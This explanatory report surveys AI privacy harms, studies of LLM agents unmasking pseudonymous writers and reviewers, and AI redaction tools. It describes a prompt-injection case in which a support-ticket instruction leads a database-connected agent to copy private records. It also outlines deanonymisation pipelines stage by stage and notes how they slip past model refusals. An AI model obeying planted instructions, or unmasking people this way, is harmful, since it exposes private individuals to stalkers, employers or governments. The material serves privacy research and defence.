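# AI-powered privacy-enhancing technologies, and whether AI can remedy the privacy harms it creates

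## What privacy harms does AI cause, and what would repair them?

A privacy-enhancing technology (PET) limits what anyone can learn about individuals while an organisation collects, uses or shares data. Deleting the names from a hospital file is a crude example. More sophisticated techniques add random noise to published statistics or let a computer process data while it is encrypted. Most of these methods began outside artificial intelligence.

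Engineers apply privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) to AI systems because these systems use a great deal of personal data. People have also started using AI models to protect privacy. For example, a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, can look for personal details in a letter and remove them. Some policy writers are hopeful about such uses. *Leveraging AI and Emerging Technology to Enhance Data Privacy and Security* (Ward, 2025), a study for the US think tank R Street, argues that AI can improve anonymisation, security and even the reading of privacy notices. Whether AI can also undo the privacy harms it causes is a harder question, and the answer depends on the harm.

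### Why removing names is not enough

Direct identifiers, such as full names and phone numbers, can each identify a person on their own, while indirect identifiers, such as birth dates, occupations and towns, do so only in combination with others. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in insurance data stripped of names. She matched the data against a public voter list that included names, ZIP codes (US postcodes), birth dates and sex.

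Sex, ZIP code and date of birth can often identify a person because they have so many possible combinations. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) examined a list of 54,805 voters. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, so most match no one and the rest often match only one person. For the whole country, Sweeney's *Identifiability Project* estimated that the three details probably single out 87% of people. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* used the 2000 census and got 63% for the ZIP code version. The better-known 87% looks too high, but both figures are a majority of Americans.

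To name someone whose record is unique in a file, an attacker also needs a second source that holds the name. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers in a public DNA project had supplied all three details, and that Sweeney's team could name 241 of them.

None of this took any AI, which makes it a useful baseline for what follows.

### What AI adds

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares 321 incidents from 2012 to 2023, drawn from a database curated by journalists, with a list of privacy wrongs that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006. In the paper's terms, AI "creates" a risk when its abilities or needs make the harm possible. It "exacerbates" a risk when the root cause lies elsewhere and AI increases the scale, scope, frequency or intensity. AI created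 or exacerbated the risk in 298 of the 321 cases. Most of the rest were ordinary failures, such as a data breach at a company whose product happened to include AI.

Their twelve categories map roughly onto seven ways in which the harms arise:

| How the harm arises | Nearest categories in Lee and colleagues, with incidents out of 321 | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data for training | Exclusion, meaning no notice or control (149); secondary use (39); increased accessibility (23) | Exacerbates |
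| Memorisation | Insecurity (17) | Exacerbates |
| Inferring traits nobody disclosed | Aggregation (49); physiognomy, meaning character read from looks or voice (27) | Creates |
| Re-identification, including by face | Identification (124) | Creates |
| Surveillance | Surveillance (150); intrusion (160) | Exacerbates |
| Fabricated intimate images | Exposure (17); distortion (20) | Creates |
| Leaks by assistants that act for a user | Disclosure (45), a loose fit | Both |

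One incident can fall under several categories, so the counts overlap. They also depend on what reporters noticed, so they may be a poor guide to how often each harm occurs.

The line between creating and exacerbating a harm is less clear than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues class identification and aggregation as risks that AI creates, partly because AI does both at new speed and scale, but they also define exacerbation as greater scale. Weld was identified using a voter list, without AI. For those two categories, it seems fairer to say that AI made old harms much easier to inflict and extended them to poorer data, such as images of blurred or half-covered faces. Realistic fabricated images are more plausibly a new harm.

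The first harm is collection, because the others depend on it. Developers gather training material with programs that copy whatever they can reach online, and Privacy International objects in *Large language models and data protection* that the people who wrote this material neither knew of this use nor agreed to it. A California artist found what she believed were photographs from her private medical file in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several image generators. Developers also collect chatbot conversations. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed the big providers' terms in *Position* and found that by September 2025 all of them trained on consumers' chats unless the user opted out. At OpenAI, clicking the thumbs-up button could release a whole conversation for training even if the user had opted out. Business customers got better terms than consumers.

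A model trained on personal data may repeat some of it. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot built on real conversations, gave out names and home addresses of the people whose messages it had learned from. The ability to reproduce passages of training data is called memorisation. Researchers usually measure it with an attack in which they give the model the opening of a training document and check whether it continues word for word. To test models without an attacker, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave three open models everyday sentences and checked every output against the full training data. At most 3 outputs in 10,000 were long passages copied whole, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 under attack. The models copied about as much as under attack in three of four tests that used no prompt or a single common word, but most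 of that text was licences, code and templates.

So memorisation looks like a modest danger to a random person on the web. Mireshghallah and Li go further and call it overrated for the first stage of training, which uses web-scale data. They worry more about fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and often private datasets, and cite work in which it raised memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%.

A model can also infer facts that nobody wrote down. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout" and about paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The post names no country, but the details together point to Qatar. A model can also infer personal traits from the ads someone sees, even if that person posts nothing. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) had an ordinary commercial model guess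 the traits of 891 Australian volunteers using only the ads Facebook had shown them, more than 435,000 in all. It inferred party preference, employment status and education better than guesses from census figures did, and at least as well as human judges, at 1/223 of the cost and 52 times the speed. An ad blocker or coupon finder with permission to read web pages could collect the same ads unnoticed. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the option to target ads by political belief in 2022, but the ads its algorithm delivered still carried information about users' politics.

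Some inferences have no sound basis. Companies and researchers have trained models to infer sexual orientation, criminality or trustworthiness from a face or a voice, a practice Lee and colleagues liken to phrenology. A false label of this kind can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, even though it exposes no secret.

Re-identification gets easier for much the same reason. An LLM can treat a writer's job, town and phrasing as indirect identifiers, and with web search it can look for the matching name. Mireshghallah and Li reproduce a query in which ChatGPT's research mode found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code, and pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

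Face recognition harms privacy by combining surveillance with identification. The US company Clearview AI built its system on three billion photographs copied from social media and other sites, and sells it to police. It is contesting a fine from the UK's data protection regulator, arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Face recognition also harms people when it misidentifies them. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a bad cheque, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. A federal judge let his suit against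 the detective proceed, holding that the constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, 2026, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*). A rule that a match is only a lead might have protected Osorio where encrypting his stored photograph would not have, but according to his complaint, the police department already had such a rule.

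Fabricating an intimate image requires even less from the victim, because an ordinary photograph is enough. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* recounts that in January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it would turn photographs of real people, reportedly including minors, into sexualised ones. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to such material. That is about one in six of the women members, but only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were live at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that set their biography or portrait beside a link to an app that "undresses" photographs, and many of the remaining traces were search results whose content may have disappeared or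 never existed.

The last group of harms, those caused by AI agents, is too recent for the taxonomy. An agent is an assistant that searches files, queries databases and sends messages for its user. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that an agent can leak private information through its queries, its stored memory and its messages to other agents, as well as through its final answer. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which an attacker planted instructions in a support ticket. An agent with full access to the company's database followed them and copied private records into the ticket.

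### PETs that protect AI's data, and AI that does the protecting

Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, groups PETs by whether they remove private information, hide it or withhold it. The main ones, in a line each:

- Pseudonymisation replaces direct identifiers with codes or invented names. Anonymisation aims further, at data in which nobody can reasonably identify the people any more.
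- Machine unlearning tries to take particular data back out of a trained model.
- Differential privacy adds measured randomness, so that one person's data can change a result only slightly.
- Federated learning trains a shared model on many devices, which send model updates and keep the raw data.
- Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stay encrypted.
- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs.
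- A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator.
- Synthetic data are artificial records that a model produces to resemble real ones.

Policy writing often conflates two relations between AI and privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). In the first, a PET protects data that an AI system uses. For example, a hospital might train a diagnostic model with differential privacy, where the protection comes from the mathematics. In the second, an AI model protects the data. Rescriber, a browser extension that Mireshghallah and Li discuss, runs a small LLM on the user's computer to find personal details in a message and offer to remove them before the message goes to a chatbot.

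Ward merges the two relations when he lists differential privacy, federated learning and homomorphic encryption as "AI-driven applications". Differential privacy dates from 2006 and can protect a table of averages without AI, and homomorphic encryption is a form of cryptography. Other examples in the same study do belong to the second relation, such as a model that generates artificial patient records, or a neural network that selects where to add noise to a dataset.

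The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Proof that differential privacy works is not evidence that an AI tool can find every name in a court file. A mathematical guarantee holds if its assumptions are true and the programmers made no mistake, but a model that searches for personal details will be right some of the time, so someone has to measure how often.

Precision and recall are the usual measures. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all true cases that it finds. Suppose a set of letters contains 100 personal details, and a tool deletes 90 passages, of which 81 are personal details and 9 are harmless. Its precision is 81 out of 90, or 90%. Its recall is 81 out of 100, or 81%, and 19 personal details remain in the letters.

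A tool that removes details needs high recall to protect people, since one missed detail may be enough to identify the writer. An attacker with low recall can still harm the people they do name. The DNA project confirmed 97% of the names that Sweeney's team proposed, allowing for nicknames, though the team's recall among the 579 was only about 40%.

### Four tests of a remedy

Four tests apply to any proposed repair, whether it is a PET, an AI tool or a law: it should address the harm it is meant to repair, reach the people harmed, work against current attackers, and leave the data useful.

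Remedies fail the first test surprisingly often. Lee and colleagues imagine using federated learning to train a classifier that supposedly identifies criminals from their faces. The photographs would stay on their owners' devices, but the classifier would be just as objectionable. Critics call it privacy washing when a company presents such a technique as a complete solution. Research also concentrates on some harms and neglects others. Mireshghallah and Li used a model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and 92% of them dealt with leaks of training data or with the exposure of users' chats to the provider and others. Another 5.8% dealt with inference of undisclosed traits, 2.0% with leaks through agents and retrieved documents, and 0.2% with the piecing together of public information about a person. Paper counts are a rough measure, but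 the available tools probably follow the same pattern.

A chatbot user can install Rescriber or change a setting, but a bystander whose photograph or old forum posts someone else feeds into a model can do neither. In Mireshghallah and Li's scheme, bystanders are the victims of both inference and aggregation. Legal remedies can miss people too. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to take down fabricated intimate images within 48 hours. The European Union sets no fixed deadline, and Shultz and colleagues criticize its rules for applying only after the harm and relying on victims to find and report the images. Criminal law can apply earlier, when an image is created. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, notes that England and Wales made it an offence in 2025 to create an intimate image of someone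 without consent, and that South Korea punishes creation with up to seven years in prison. No PET on the list above offers comparable protection to a woman whose public portrait is used to make such an image.

The third test needs repeating as models improve. Mireshghallah and Li observe that before 2024, work on inferring traits mostly concerned the numerical representations inside neural networks, which few people handle. Since then, anyone with a chatbot has been able to run such attacks on plain text. Resisting the older attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a method can resist the current ones.

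Utility, or usefulness, conflicts with all the rest, since deleting a dataset protects everyone in it but leaves nothing to use. Ward illustrates the trade-off with a basketball team that makes 33.9% of its three-point shots. If the coach adds enough noise to report "about 30%", outsiders learn little about any one player, but also little about the team. If he reports 33.5%, the figure is nearly right, but it is easier to work out which players keep missing.

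## How well can AI identify people who write under a pseudonym?

A pseudonym hides a writer's name but not the details they mention, such as a former employer or home town. This used to be enough to protect most people, because piecing those details together took a skilled investigator hours. AI models can now do it in minutes. They often succeed with people who have left a lot of writing or personal detail in public, and rarely with people who have not. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides the main measurement, building on a 2008 attack and later work on guessing personal traits.

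### From film ratings to forum posts

Netflix once released its subscribers' film ratings, without names, for a prize competition. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could match such records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method, now known as the Netflix Prize attack, compared the films, ratings and dates in two profiles and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if it scored clearly higher than the next best.

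The 2008 attack needed structured data and experts to design the matching. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to LLM agents with instructions in plain English. They drew 1,000 Netflix users, copied a few ratings from each, blurred the stars and dates, and asked the agent whose ratings they were. With eight ratings per user, the agents and the 2008 method were both right at least 97% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 identified 79.2% of the users, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method. Claude 4.5 did worse than the 2008 method, identifying 53.3%, and its results varied a lot between samples.

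Ko and colleagues also tried messier data, the search histories that AOL published in 2006. They picked 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and a web-searching agent produced 10 names that the researchers could confirm from public sources. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches it contains about illness, debt or divorce.

Trait inference came after the Netflix attack and before these agents. In work published in 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues reported that LLMs could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary forum posts with high accuracy. Inferring these traits does not by itself identify the writer. Lermen and colleagues point to AutoProfiler, a 2025 system that got 85–92% of traits right but relied on humans for the last step, finding the person on LinkedIn.

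### The February 2026 study

Lermen and colleagues automated that last step. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles there linked to their LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts, removing names, handles and web addresses but keeping details such as universities, hobbies and approximate ages. An agent with a web search tool then tried to identify each person from the summary.

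The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, misidentified 25, and nearly always abstained on the rest. Its recall was 67% at 90% precision, and each profile cost $1 to $4. In two smaller tests on Reddit, it identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for advice about software careers. The career posts were often too generic to identify the writer.

This kind of test doesn't show how much of the work the search engine did, and it gives no way of trading recall against precision. So the researchers also built a pipeline that matches profiles within a fixed pool of candidates. It has four stages:

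- Extract: a model condenses a person's posts into a short profile of interests, circumstances and habits.
- Search: software converts each profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and shortlists the candidates whose numbers are closest.
- Reason: a stronger model compares the shortlist with the target and picks one candidate or none.
- Calibrate: each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards those below a chosen level.

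The table gives recall when the attacker sets that level for 99% precision.

| Task in Lermen and colleagues | Candidates | Adapted Netflix Prize attack | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in the main film forum to their posts in smaller film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's older posts to their newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

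In the LinkedIn task, the search stage alone reached 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the shortlist. The 45.1% figure may be less reliable than it looks, because the paper's analysis of pool size reports 33.0% for what appears to be the same test. Both figures are far above the older method's result.

The film task was hard because the profiles contained only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had only one film in common between their two sets of posts. At a looser 90% precision, the pipeline found 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

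### Why the true rate could be lower

Researchers can score an attack only if they know who owns each account, and people who are really hiding their identity don't reveal that. The Hacker News users had published the link to their real identities themselves, so they may never have cared about anonymity, and they probably mentioned their jobs and cities more freely than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and call these profiles much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Splitting one Reddit history in two avoids that selection but adds a different bias, because two halves of one account resemble each other more than someone's public account resembles their secret one.

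Their defence is that only recall is inflated. They see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker should guess wrongly more often about ordinary accounts than about these. That is plausible for the rate of wrong guesses, but precision also depends on how many targets are in the candidate pool at all, and in the LinkedIn task every one of them was. The paper gives the relation as

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

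Here π is the share of targets with a true match in the pool, and TPR is recall. FMR is the share of matchable targets to whom the attack gives a wrong name, and FPIR is the share of unmatchable targets to whom it gives any name. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 accounts, of which only 100 have a match. The attack correctly names 45 of those 100, gives no name for the other 55, and wrongly names 1% of the 9,900 accounts without a match. The result is 45 right names and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 31%.

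Lermen and colleagues calculate from the Reddit data that a simpler version of their pipeline would keep a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. To do so, it would have to wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. The test included only 5,000 such accounts, too few to measure a rate that small, so the study doesn't settle how well an attack on a whole platform would work. False matches are much less of a problem for a stalker or an employer who already has good reason to think a particular person posts on a particular forum.

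The authors think AI has mainly changed the cost of identifying people. A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues that the models use, but investigators are expensive, so they went after valuable targets. At a few dollars a profile, a government could try to identify every critic on a forum, or an advertiser every customer.

### The interviews Anthropic redacted

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned a publication. An agent with web search matched six of the 24 to particular works, some of them dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Exposure could hurt participants,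 since some had admitted doubting their technical skills or had implicitly criticized colleagues.

Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. Their agent proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be correct after reading the evidence. Neither team could check its answers against a list of participants, so the identifications are unconfirmed.

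*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, covered all 1,250 interviews. To filter out flukes, it normally accepted a name only if at least three of four runs named the same person. That left 43 people, or 3.4%, with scientists overrepresented. But a model can make the same mistake three times, so agreement between runs is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer.

Wen and Li therefore generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about themselves. The five best set-ups identified 47–48% of these people. Like the Hacker News users, they had a public presence, so the figure does not apply to the general population. Occupation made a large difference. When only confident answers were counted, the models identified an average of 51% of professors, whose papers and posts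 are indexed online, and 6% of actors, who share their credits with other cast members.

Three of the models also named 15–28% of the people with web search switched off, from what they had picked up in training.

### Naming the author of a single document

Lermen's pipeline relies mostly on what people say about themselves. In 2026, other researchers tested whether a model can identify an anonymous document's author from its subject and writing. Much of this work concerns peer review, in which academics judge each other's papers anonymously, partly so that they can be frank.

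In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a model searched 147,367 anonymous reviews for another review by the same person. It compared the original review with the others in small groups, kept the most likely matches and repeated the process. It placed a review by the same person in its top five in 7 of 25 test cases (28%) and in its top 20 in 11 (44%). Random guessing would almost never succeed, but 25 cases is a small sample.

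Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, all experts in the area. The model picked the right author 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. They present this as a nearly fourfold improvement on humans. But random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the human result is odd and makes a poor baseline. It is fairer to say that the model did about twice as well as chance.

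In November, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reported a much stronger result. The researchers gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Adding the conference's public list of reviewers to the prompt raised accuracy from 55% to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews.

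On new Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older. Fable was right on 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but on only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there in that time. A model's stated familiarity with a name also predicts whether it will identify that person. Among the conference reviewers, Fable was right on 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and on none by people it rated as unknown.

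*What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) presented the study to philosophers, but its title overstates the findings. Fable identified only 26% of the 860 Reddit users even once. Established academics do have more reason to worry, because they publish a great deal under their own names. An attacker can also use Fable's stated confidence to tell which guesses are likely to be right. On the public texts, Fable was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence.

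Subject matter explains part of this success. Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12% of 34 recent papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Still, these results fit the cost argument less well than the earlier ones do, because even a well-paid human investigator probably could not identify who wrote a single unsigned review half the time without reference material.

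Chatbot prompts can also reveal who wrote them. Some services pass a user's questions to an AI company without revealing who asked. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, compared such prompts with users' earlier conversations. They could link at least one conversation to its owner for about 50–75% of users in a set of coding chats, but for at most about 10% in a set of general chats. These figures allow the attack to wrongly match 10% of outsiders, which would produce many false matches in a search through millions of users.

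### What companies can do about it

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after it released the interviews, suggesting that it withdraw the dataset and ask participants for consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to let it publish the raw transcripts, and called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page and, as of January 8, 2026, had done nothing more. The interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them.

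Lermen and colleagues suggest that forums could limit bulk downloads and automated copying of posts. They are pessimistic about having AI models refuse to identify people, because each stage of their pipeline looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Sometimes there is no suspicious request to refuse, as in one test by Ko and colleagues, where Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases when asked for a harmless analysis.

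Models also refuse inconsistently. Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Anthropic's coding tool, but on only 14 when they used the developer API. Wen and Li tried adding an instruction not to identify anyone. On a sample of 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the responses that named nobody, the model had already found the person's name in its search results. A company's safeguards also don't bind people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, and two of the five best set-ups in that study used models that anyone can download.

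## Can AI make text anonymous?

Publishers cannot control which models strangers will run on a text, so they have to protect it before publishing it. AI tools are better than older software at removing identifying details, mainly because they find more of the names and numbers. But none of them makes text reliably anonymous, because readers and models can often identify people from ordinary phrases about their work or family, and deleting those phrases can remove what made the text useful.

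The available tools either match patterns and recognise names, label every word as private or not, or rewrite the passage.

### Pattern matching and name recognition

Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source toolkit, combines written rules with named entity recognition, in which a small language model marks the words that name a person, place or organisation. A rule might look for sixteen digits in a row and give the match a higher confidence score if a word such as "card" is nearby. The operator decides whether to mask, replace or scramble each item found. Because the rules can be inspected and give the same result every time, the method suits companies that have to account for what they did.

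Presidio also misses a lot of personal information. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) tested it on more than 10,000 customer-service conversations containing invented customer details. Presidio found 56% of those details, and a comparable Google product found 65%. Presidio accepts custom rules, so an operator who knew a shop's format for order numbers could probably get better results.

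*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, which uses artificial records in 25 languages and covers 51 types of personal detail. On a sample of 1,000 records, Presidio found 23% of the complete details and 2% of the partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last digits of an account number. It found 7% of the details ranked as most sensitive, which include religion, health and criminal offences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose LLM, found 77% of the most sensitive details and 84% of the partial ones. The sensitivity ranking is the least reliable part of the data, since human checkers often disagreed with it, but the 70-point gap is too large for those disagreements to explain.

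Even a perfect name finder would miss some clues. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) gives the example of a commenter who walked over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so a reader who remembers it knows where the writer lived.

### OpenAI Privacy Filter

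In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal details in text. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop. OpenAI built it from an ordinary text-generating model. OpenAI (2026) explains in the model card, the technical description published with the model, that the developers replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that assigns labels. They also let the model use the words on both sides of each word as context.

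The filter looks for eight kinds of information: names of private people, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It processes a text in three steps.

1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. For each token, it calculates the probability of 33 possible labels. One label means "nothing private". The other 32 are four for each category, marking a token as the beginning, middle or end of a detail, or as a whole detail by itself.
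3. It picks the best sequence of labels for the text as a whole and masks the passages that the sequence marks as private.

The model card gives the example "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." If each word were one token, the right labels would be beginning and end of a name for "Ben Morgan", nothing for "lives at", and beginning, middle and end of an address for "12 3rd St." Choosing the most likely label for each token separately could produce an impossible sequence, such as the middle of an address with no beginning, and leave part of the address visible. The filter therefore uses a standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, to find the best-scoring sequence of labels among those that make sense.

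The operator can also adjust six settings that control how readily the filter starts, continues or ends a passage it marks as private. Setting it to start passages more readily raises recall but also masks more harmless words. The eight categories, however, are fixed unless the operator trains the model further, and none of them covers a person's employer, job, illness or religion.

### Why the same filter scores 0.96 and 0.46

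Researchers usually compare detectors by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A tool with 90% precision and 81% recall has an F1 of 0.85. A perfect tool scores 1. F1 falls below the ordinary average when precision and recall differ. With 100% precision and 10% recall, the average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, although recall matters more when the aim is to protect people.

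OpenAI reported an F1 of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a large artificial dataset. In August, Uppala (2026) published *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, an independent test on 32 datasets. The scores on some of them were much lower.

| Test | Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model card | Artificial personal data | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Uppala | Artificial personal data | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
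| Uppala | Customer support, English | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Uppala | Medical consultations | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The top two rows appear to use the same dataset, and part of the difference between them comes from the scoring. OpenAI's headline figure is scored token by token, while Uppala counts a detail only if the filter marks exactly the right characters. OpenAI's own result drops to 0.93 when scored by whole details. On a set of computer code containing passwords, the same change lowers the filter's score from 0.84 to 0.62.

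In Uppala's three rows, recall hardly changes but precision falls, and much of that fall probably comes from how the datasets define personal data. The medical dataset, which is also artificial, labels only details about the person asking the question, so the filter loses points if it masks the name of that person's sister. OpenAI's own F1 on this dataset and its legal counterpart rose from 0.55 to 0.96 after the developers trained the filter on a tenth of the data. This quick improvement suggests that the filter was mostly learning the dataset's conventions, including some unusual account numbers.

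Hsu and Berlin (2026) show in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* how much labelling conventions affect a detector's score. They had an LLM relabel two datasets using detailed written definitions. One dataset had originally labelled the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. On that dataset, the same output from their own detector caught 92% of social security numbers according to the new labels and 24% according to the old ones. F1 scores from different datasets are therefore weak evidence of whether a filter will work on a particular hospital's letters.

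But some of the weakness is real. The filter's recall on medical text was 82%, so it missed nearly one labelled detail in five. Averaged over five datasets, its F1 was 0.78 for e-mail addresses, which all look alike, and 0.40 for people's names. In OpenAI's stress tests, recall was 67% when the writer spelled out digits as words, 63% when there were odd spaces, and 21% for an address with no surrounding words to identify it. The filter also struggles when someone says that "marigold" will stand for their account number and gives the number much later.

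OpenAI's announcement says plainly that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text.

Larger LLMs usually find more personal information. In the test by Vats and colleagues, F1 was 0.20 for Presidio, 0.51 for Privacy Filter, 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Uppala found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had 95% recall on the medical text, though it did worse than the filter on the more regular artificial data. Today's models would probably do better. But a hospital that uses a commercial LLM has to send the unprotected text to another company, whereas it can run a filter on its own computer.

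### Rewriting the clues

An LLM can also replace a detail instead of blanking it out. Albanese and colleagues told two locally run models to swap names, numbers and addresses for realistic invented ones of the same type. Recall on the customer-service conversations rose to 99%. The text stays readable, and an outsider can't easily tell which details are invented.

That last advantage may be small. In a trial of 100 queries, *SurrogateShield* (2026) tested whether an LLM could recover the original values. The LLM recovered 1.53% of the values replaced with visible placeholders and none of those replaced with realistic substitutes.

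The 99% covers eight listed types of detail, such as customer names and order numbers, so it leaves out clues like the left shark. Staab and colleagues designed a method for those. Their iterative anonymiser uses one LLM as an attacker and another as an editor:

1. The attacker reads the text and guesses traits from a list, such as the writer's age, sex and location, giving its reasons.
2. The editor receives the text and the guesses. It removes the clues behind them or makes them vaguer.
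3. The attacker tries again on the edited text, without seeing the earlier version.
4. The loop ends when the attacker can't infer any of the listed traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

An invented sentence about a fictional island illustrates the difference between masking and rewriting. The edits are also invented, but they follow the method.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm Marta Olsen, the only vet on Skarrow, and I missed the election count in 2024 because my twins were arriving. |
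| After masking | I'm NAME, the only vet on PLACE, and I missed the election count in DATE because my twins were arriving. |
| After one round of rewriting | I'm a vet in a remote area, and I missed an election count because my twins were arriving. |
| After two rounds | I work with animals, and I missed a public event because of a birth in my family. |

The masked version hides all three obvious details. But an attacker can still guess that the writer had twins on election night and lives somewhere small, probably an island because of the word "on". A list of rural vets and a local newspaper might be enough to find her. In the first round, the editor removes "only" and the hint of an island. The attacker can still infer her profession and the twins, so the second round makes both vaguer. The sentence is then hard to trace, but also useless to anyone studying how vets on remote islands cope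 with parental leave.

Staab and colleagues argue that anonymisers should be judged by what an attacker can still infer. Suppose someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. Either statement gives away the writer's age, so a tool that masks only one removes half of the clues but doesn't hide the age.

By that standard, the loop helped but still left a good deal of information exposed. On real Reddit comments, three rounds reduced the attacker's accuracy from 66.3% to 45.3%. The method beat Microsoft's commercial tool on both privacy and usefulness, and the 50 people in a separate study preferred the LLM's versions. The accuracy figures are the share of traits guessed correctly, so they do not show how many people an attacker could name.

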